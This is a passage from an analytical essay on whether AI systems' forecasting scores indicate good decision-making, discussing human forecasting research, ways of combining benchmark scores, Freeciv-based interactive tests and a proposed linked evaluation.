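These are good reasons to think that something about forecasting affects profit, but the 8% looks too large to come from the measured changes in hiring and investment. Suppose a firm's wage bill is five times its profit, and its investment equals its profit. Even if the extra staff and machines produced nothing, hiring 0.2% too many people would cost it 1% of its profit and investing 2.5% too much would cost another 2.5%, which together is less than half of the 8%. Comparing a firm with itself over time can't rule out temporary causes. A firm that misjudges the economy in a given year may also be misjudging demand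 for its own products, or a temporary problem such as a change of leadership may be damaging both its forecasts and its profits.

Differences between firms are even harder to interpret, because larger, older and more productive firms made more accurate forecasts. In a simple comparison, some of the apparent benefit of forecasting would come from size and good management. Csaszar and colleagues cite newer work by Bloom and others (2026) as showing that firms with better foresight have systematically higher productivity and performance. That pattern fits the fourth premise, but it would also appear if well-run firms were better at most things.

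Finance chiefs' forecasting habits are also correlated with their companies' decisions. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), the economists Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market. The finance chiefs gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time but did so only 36% of the time. Companies with more overconfident finance chiefs invested and borrowed more. Higher investment and borrowing are not in themselves mistakes, so this correlation doesn't show that overconfident finance chiefs made worse decisions.

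### Experienced people who forecast badly

People who make important decisions for a living often don't forecast well, which suggests that forecasting and deciding are at least partly different skills. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found widespread overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials. In Tetlock's early research, political experts asked in 1988 about events such as the end of apartheid struggled to beat simple statistical models. Superforecasters were roughly 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts on the same questions, according to a 2016 study that Mellers and colleagues cite in their work on judgment tasks.

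One explanation is that these professionals decide badly too. In another experiment that Mellers and colleagues describe, the wording of risky choices swayed intelligence analysts more than it swayed college students. Many officials also rarely learn how accurate they were, because nobody scores their vague predictions. But their jobs may depend on skills that forecasting doesn't measure, such as negotiating, managing a department and carrying out a plan. In any case, a senior position is poor evidence that someone decides well, since confident people may win promotion whether or not they are right.

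A study of entrepreneurs by Peterson and Wu (2021) suggests that practical experience can make foresight worse. According to Csaszar and colleagues, whose team includes Peterson, the study found that entrepreneurs with more experience of execution were worse at predicting how long a product would take to reach the market. An experienced founder might still get the product to market sooner than a novice who predicted the date correctly. The novice would get the better forecasting score, but an investor might sensibly prefer the founder.

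### Giving decision-makers a better forecast

A government doesn't need to forecast well if it can get forecasts from somebody who does. The studies of individuals and firms above can't show whether those forecasts improve its decisions, because the Japanese firms produced their own forecasts and the tournament measured its forecasters' accuracy but not how officials used the forecasts.

A forecast can lose much of its value when it is reported to decision-makers in words instead of numbers. Intelligence analysts prefer words such as "likely". In their surveys of superforecasters, Mellers and colleagues asked for the lowest and highest probabilities that such words could plausibly mean in an intelligence report. In the second survey, the average range for "likely" was 33 percentage points wide among superforecasters and 46 among undergraduates. The neighbour in the sanctions case should withdraw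 its troops if the chance of sanctions is above about 63%. If its intelligence service reports only that sanctions are "likely", its leaders could reasonably read that as 55% or 85%. They would keep the troops in place on the first reading and withdraw them on the second.

Blame for past mistakes can also distort what analysts report. In their study of the tournament, Mellers and colleagues describe how analysts become readier to raise an alarm after missing a threat, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001, and more reluctant after a false alarm, as with Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". A minister who receives a warning from analysts under this pressure can't tell how much of it reflects the evidence and how much is a reaction to the last inquiry. Mellers and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy over the long term,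 so that one failure doesn't decide how analysts behave.

The minister may need more than an accurate number. De Neufville, the forecaster who works with Preseen, argues in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome. They also want to know why the outcome is likely, what would make it less likely and how it compares with the alternatives. Groups of human forecasters are often too slow and expensive to answer all those questions. He expects AI to make forecasts more useful because decision-makers can keep asking it questions. He has an interest in that conclusion, but his complaint about single probabilities also applies to the sanctions case.

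Even a useful forecast may require people to change how they work, as the online retailer's staff had to when they got a better sales model. The design of an AI tool can also affect how people work. Csaszar and colleagues cite a study by Camuffo and others (2026) in which it determined whether people examined an AI assistant's suggestions critically or simply handed the task over. In another study they cite, by Kanis and others (2026), using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about strategic decisions but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when time was short.

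The clearest test would be to give forecasts to a random half of a group of similar decision-makers and compare the two halves' results. Comparing those who choose to buy forecasts with those who don't would be misleading. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that large firms and firms sensitive to the economy forecast better because they gain more from accuracy. These firms would probably also be the first to buy forecasts and the best equipped to use them.

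### Why the link in people may not carry over to AI

In people, there is probably a modest link between forecasting well and deciding well. The link may not extend to AI systems, so a system with a superforecaster's score may not have a superforecaster's judgment. A correlation among people depends on what makes people differ from one another, and AI systems differ for other reasons.

Suppose each person's skills are the sum of a general ability, g, and a separate knack for each task:

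forecasting skill = g + a

deciding skill = g + b

Suppose a person's forecasting skill is g + a and their deciding skill is g + b, where g, a and b are unrelated and vary equally. The two skills then have a correlation of 0.5. Someone who is 2 points above average at forecasting will be, on average, 1 point above average at deciding, because half of their advantage comes from g. Now suppose a developer trains an AI system on thousands of past forecasting questions and improves its forecasting by 2 points, entirely through a. Its deciding skill hasn't changed, but anyone who applied the human correlation would conclude that it had risen by 1 point.

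In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters assigned to teams became more accurate, partly because team members shared articles and challenged one another's reasoning. Their improved scores don't show that they had become better at running a company or choosing a mortgage. Much of the scaffolding in AI forecasting systems does the same job as a team, and it can raise a system's score without changing the model inside it.

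Practice may also weaken the link between intelligence and accuracy. In the tournament, the correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy was 0.22 on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had predicted such a fall if practice reduced the advantage of the more intelligent forecasters. If practice caused the fall, high forecasting accuracy is weaker evidence of general ability after long practice than at the start. A developer can give an AI system far more practice than any forecaster had in the two-year tournament.

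AI systems may also achieve the same score in a different way. De Neufville thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, because language models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience. But he now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, an AI system's excellent score may be evidence mainly of thorough research, rather than of judgment as a person's would be. That research would help a government in the sanctions case, but it might not help much with a private negotiation that left no documents to search.

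People often give different answers to the same question on different days, so a person whose forecasts are consistent is probably careful. Csaszar and colleagues point out that language models can give highly consistent answers if users fix their instructions and settings. This consistency improves their forecasts, but it isn't a sign of the care that would make a person reliable in other work.

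Forecasting well and deciding well could still go together in AI. Training that improves general reasoning would raise g in the example above, and so improve both skills. If most of the differences between AI systems came from such training, the link could even be stronger than it is in people. The battery simulation, where the better forecasters were the worse managers, is a weak reason not to assume this.

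A general-purpose model that forecasts well with a simple prompt and no special training on forecasting questions probably owes more of its score to general ability than a specialised system with the same score does. The specialised system may owe more to its search tools, its method of combining forecasts and its practice on similar questions. The two would be equally good sources of forecasts, but the general-purpose model's score would therefore be better evidence that it could also decide well.

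## Combining forecasting scores with interactive tests

A government choosing an AI adviser, or deciding whether to let an AI system act alone, may want evidence from both forecasts of real events and interactive tests in which the system acts and others react. How to combine the results depends on what the government will use them for.

### An index, a profile or a minimum level

Suppose testers score two systems from 0 to 1 on forecasting and on action, meaning their results in interactive tests.

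| | Forecasting | Action | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | At least 0.5 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | No |
| System Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |

The arithmetic mean gives the two systems the same score. The geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, puts Y ahead because it penalises uneven results. The ranking also depends on the weights. If forecasting counted for 60% of the arithmetic mean, X would lead by 0.66 to 0.60, and if it counted for 40%, X would trail by 0.54 to 0.60.

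Real systems' scores can be just as uneven. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations expand, trade and fight. The models forecast events in the game, inferred hidden facts such as how aggressive each civilisation was, and predicted the effects of changes the researchers made. On a scale from a simple baseline (0%) to an estimated ceiling (100%), Kimi K3 scored 37%, 3% and 27% on these three tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30%, 26% and 19%. Their arithmetic means are close, at 22% and 25%, but their geometric means are further apart, at 14% and 24%.

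An index also depends on the zero point chosen for each scale. One CivWorldBench measure scores predictions of how large an effect will be, with zero set at a total error twice the size of the effects. A program that always predicted no effect would score 72%, while the best of the eleven models scored 66% in the main setting.

A profile avoids these choices by reporting each score separately, which is already common practice. Yang and colleagues rank models separately on accuracy, calibration and betting returns, and Xu and colleagues argue that no single measure of error can compare a badly calibrated probability, a late warning and an unprofitable trade. A profile works well for choosing an adviser, because a government that makes its own decisions could use System X for its forecasts and disregard its score of 0.3 for action.

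A minimum-level design requires a system to reach a set score on every part of the test. This suits decisions about autonomous agents, because excellent forecasts do not compensate for losing badly to an opponent who adapts. The same design can help estimate risk, because a harmful plan might require anticipation, choice and influence together. An agent that reaches the set level on all three therefore deserves the most concern.

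A low score on one part is weaker reassurance, since an agent with poor forecasts could get better ones from another system. Measurement error can also produce a low score. If a system's true level is 0.55 on both parts, the threshold is 0.5 and each score has a standard error of 0.05, the system will score below the threshold on at least one part about 29% of the time. An evaluator looking for dangerous agents should therefore set the threshold below the level that would cause concern.

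An averaged index is most useful for tracking progress because it gives a single trend to follow, provided the tests and weights stay the same. But it could rise for years even if only the forecasting scores improved, so its publisher should also report the score for each component.

### Forecasting and general capability

Forecasting and action might correlate simply because more capable models are better at both, so a correlation would not by itself show that forecasting scores are useful for predicting action. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

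Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a measure improves a prediction when added to what testers already know. One way to estimate it is the partial correlation, which removes the part of a correlation that a third measure explains. If F is forecasting, A is action, G is general capability and r is the correlation between two of them, the partial correlation is

(r_FA − r_FG × r_AG) ÷ √((1 − r_FG²) × (1 − r_AG²))

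Suppose forecasting scores and action scores have a correlation of 0.7, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with general capability. The partial correlation between the two scores, controlling for general capability, is then (0.7 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.17. Someone who already knew a model's general capability would learn little about its action score from its forecasting score.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied a similar idea to 96 model configurations on a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks. Four were "economic" benchmarks, which stand in for paid professional work. Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, a three-factor summary explained 81%, and release date and scale alone explained 46%. The three-factor summary's advantage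 over the plain average remained when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, but it reversed under a different family of statistical methods.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study of forecasting and interactive tests. Researchers could collect models from many developers, using one configuration of each. They would measure general capability with benchmarks that include neither forecasting nor games, then score the models' forecasts of events after every model's training cutoff, without giving the models market prices. The models would then play against opponents and in scenarios that were not used to develop the models.

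The researchers would predict the action scores from general capability and release date, then add the forecasting scores as another predictor. They would fit the formula on some developers' models and test it on other developers' models, so that its predictions could not succeed merely by reflecting a developer's style. The forecasting scores would have incremental validity if adding them reduced the errors on the held-out models by more than chance would explain.

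The main obstacle is the small number of models. If the true partial correlation were 0.3, a study of 30 independent models would have only about a 35% chance of finding a statistically significant result. An 80% chance would require about 86 models, or about 280 if the partial correlation were 0.17.

Models from the same developer are not independent either, because they share data and training methods. Thirty models in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, carry roughly as much information as 10 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for related forecasting questions. The chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 would then fall to about 12%.

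Noisy tests make the problem worse. When Csaszar and colleagues ranked 19 models on two sets of Kickstarter projects, the two rankings correlated at only about 0.54. If both sets were equally noisy, even a perfect measure of the models' underlying foresight would correlate with either ranking at only about 0.73 (the square root of 0.54).

### Correlations between existing benchmarks

Several 2026 studies compare models' scores on forecasting benchmarks with their results in games, but the models mostly make predictions about a game rather than play it. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave models a report on a Freeciv game at turn 60 and asked about events up to turn 270, such as whether a civilisation's treasury would pass a given amount. Across 30 models, accuracy on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on ForecastBench's dataset questions,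 and about the same correlation, 0.48, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability.

Li and colleagues report much higher correlations between CivWorldBench and real-world forecasting, but for only a few models. The table compares them with those for a general capability index from the company Artificial Analysis, using the same models.

| Real-world forecasting test | Models | Correlation with CivWorldBench | Correlation with general index |
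|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, all questions | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ForecastBench, dataset questions | 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prophet Arena | 3 | 0.51 | −0.65 |

The general index predicted real-world forecasting better than *CivWorldBench* scores did in three of the four comparisons, and the exception included only three models. Even with four models, a perfect correlation could not reach statistical significance in the test Li and colleagues used. The abstract of *CivWorldBench* correctly says that its scores track forecasting leaderboards more closely than they track the general index, but this doesn't show that the game is the better predictor of forecasting.

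In the published scores of the five FutureEval models, the partial correlation between CivWorldBench and FutureEval, holding the general index constant, is 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 0.98. This interval is so wide that the five models provide almost no evidence about incremental validity.

Matching models across benchmarks is also unreliable, because results under the same model name can come from different reasoning settings or surrounding software. Xu and colleagues declined to build leaderboards from separate papers, partly because an audit of 12 benchmark papers found that some left out details of the software.

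Evidence is mixed on whether other tests predict how well models do on agent benchmarks, which involve tasks such as repairing software. *PACE* (2026) argues that success on these tasks should be predictable from cheaper tests, because both need abilities such as planning and checking work. *APTBench* (2025) reports weak and mostly negative correlations between general and agent benchmarks, although such correlations can arise by chance or because the models compared are similarly strong. The agent tasks involve code and customer service, so neither paper provides much evidence about how well models play against a rival.

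### Changing the adviser and keeping the player

Testers can work around the shortage of models by giving one player advice from different forecasters. The test's precision then depends on the number of game situations, which testers can increase at will.

Li and colleagues did this with an agent that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to control one civilisation. In 36 game situations, the agent either reviewed its own plan or revised it after receiving forecasts and advice from another model. It then played each plan four times, for 20 turns each time.

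| Adviser | Forecasting score in CivWorldBench | Gain in game score over self-review | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 37% | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24% | 0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |

The best forecaster gave the least useful advice, but the interval for each model's advice includes zero. In a direct comparison, Claude's advice was worth 1.94 points more than Kimi's (interval 0.55 to 3.54). That is one of six possible pairs, and Li and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that forecasting rank is a poor guide to how useful a model's advice is.

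Individual games show what good advice involved. In one, the agent treated a conditional chance of losing cities as a certainty. Claude corrected this and told it to spend its remaining gold on one well-placed defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and this slowed research.

Proposing a good plan also proved to be a different skill from recognising one. When Li and colleagues picked whichever plan did best in trial runs, including the advisers' plans raised the score in later runs by 2.36 points, compared with choosing among only the agent's own plans. When they used the advisers' forecasts to pick the plan instead, none of the four advisers produced a clear gain.

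*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, which kept the forecaster fixed and changed the rules for trading on its predictions. Explicit rules about which bets to take, how much to stake and how much risk to accept seemed to improve results considerably, though the sample was modest. Both experiments test whether one part of the process affects results without requiring dozens of models.

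### A proposal for a linked test

A linked test would have a system forecast and then act within one scenario, so that testers could see where it went wrong. The full sequence below is a proposal, and the last column shows which parts researchers already use.

| Step | What it isolates | Score | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast as a bystander | Anticipation | Distance from the frequencies in many replays | Simulated forecasting tests, usually with one outcome per question |
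| Forecast the result of each option | Knowledge of what actions cause | The same, for every option | Small sets of tests in Freeciv |
| Choose an option | Judgment about payoffs | Payoff lost compared with the best option | Experiments on stated beliefs and choices |
| Play against opponents who adapt | Adaptation and influence | Payoff compared with a reference player | Games, usually without the earlier steps |

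In a simulated version of the sanctions case, the system would first read about two other governments in a dispute and forecast what each would do. The testers would replay the dispute many times from the same saved point. Lee and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts against how often each action occurs in such replays, which removes most of the luck involved in scoring against a single outcome.

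The system would then take the government's place and forecast the chance of a withdrawal under each option. The testers can run every option from the same point, so they can score forecasts about options that nobody would choose and avoid the confounding that affects real conditional forecasts. They should also include a trivial change as a placebo. Most of the CivWorldBench models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they revised their forecasts about as much for trivial changes as for real ones.

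The third step assumes that a withdrawal is worth 10 to the government. The table compares one system's forecasts with the results of the replays.

| Option | Cost | True chance of withdrawal | True average payoff | System's forecast | Payoff implied by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 25% | 2.5 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Sanctions | 2 | 40% | 2.0 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Private offer | 1 | 50% | 4.0 | 45% | 3.5 |

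This system would impose sanctions and lose 2 compared with the private offer, entirely because of its forecast. If a system with perfect forecasts still imposed sanctions, the same loss would come entirely from its choice. The testers could check the diagnosis by telling each system the true chances and asking it to choose again, at which point the first system should switch to the private offer. The testers could also invite systems to propose their own options, and run those too.

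In the last step, the system would play the dispute over many rounds. Each opponent would come in two versions, one that keeps its habits and one that learns from the system's past moves. The difference in the system's payoffs against the two versions would measure how well it copes with an opponent that adapts. Running some games with messages and public commitments, and others without, would show how much the system gains from influencing its opponent. The testers would ask for forecasts of the opponent's next move in only half of the games, since asking can change how a system plays.

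Fresh scenarios limit contamination because a system cannot remember the outcome of a dispute that has not yet been simulated. The testers would generate new names, payoffs and hidden motives for each round of testing, keep some opponents secret until the round begins, and retire the scenarios afterwards.

A system could still know the rules beforehand, because Freeciv's code is public and a developer could train on thousands of games from the same generator. Li and colleagues varied the rules, maps and difficulty in 250 of their 475 game worlds, which helps separate knowledge of one setting from broader skill. A stricter check would add a rule that was in no earlier version and measure how far each system's results fell.

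### Cost, artificial worlds and chosen opponents

Interactive tests take a lot of computing time and money. Li and colleagues used about 3,600 hours of GPU time, 5,000 CPU core-hours of game simulation and $2,500 of access to commercial models. To save money, they tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on only a tenth of the benchmark.

The results are also noisy. In a longer experiment with 76 games in each condition, forecasts and advice from a second copy of Flash-Next raised the agent's average score from 157.5 to 164.0, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −4.2 to 17.3. If the true gain were 6.5 points, the researchers would need about 200 games in each condition to expect the interval to exclude zero.

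Simulated worlds also reflect their designers' choices. In the standard version of Freeciv, several personality traits had little or no effect on how civilisations behaved, and wars rarely ended. Li and colleagues had to change the game's code before traits and ceasefires could matter. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting rule-based opponents may not carry over to adaptive, human-like ones.

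The ranking of defenders can depend on the mix of opponents. In the two-site game described earlier, some attackers may adapt while the rest keep striking B 80% of the time. A defender who always guards B does better on average than one who randomises correctly if fewer than one attacker in 16 adapts, and worse if more do. This is another reason to report results separately for each type of opponent.

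Unlike real events, simulations let testers produce as many rare shocks as they need. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses ForecastBench-Sim to study wars, conquests and changes of regime. According to Lee and colleagues, treasuries far in the future fell below a model's 10th-percentile forecast about half the time in the study, rather than the 10% expected of a calibrated model. Real tournaments might take decades to collect enough disasters to reveal such a flaw.

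### Anchor or secondary measure

The case for keeping forecasting as the anchor is that it is scored against real events, such as a Hungarian election or a war, whose outcomes testers cannot control. Testers can also compare AI systems with skilled people on the same events. Forecasting can also provide a check on simulations. If the systems that best predict a simulated dispute are poor at predicting real ones, success in the simulation may reflect little more than knowledge of the game. An assessment anchored in forecasting would therefore give weight to an interactive test only if systems forecasting it as bystanders ranked in much the same order as they did on real forecasting questions.

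The case for treating forecasting as secondary is that a system can buy forecasts or look them up. FutureSearch sells them for a dollar or two each, and market prices are free to check. Csaszar and colleagues expect that if good AI predictions become widespread, the advantage will shift to those who have better information, frame problems better and act on forecasts faster. A forecasting score would then measure something every competitor has. Even Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch said, in the interview published by The Transcript Desk, that the link between forecasting and making money in finance "isn't that clear", because most traders profit in other ways.

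The argument for using forecasting scores as the anchor is stronger for an AI adviser, because people will weigh its forecasts before acting. For an autonomous agent, interactive test results should take priority despite their cost, because forecasting scores don't show whether an opponent could exploit the agent's habits.
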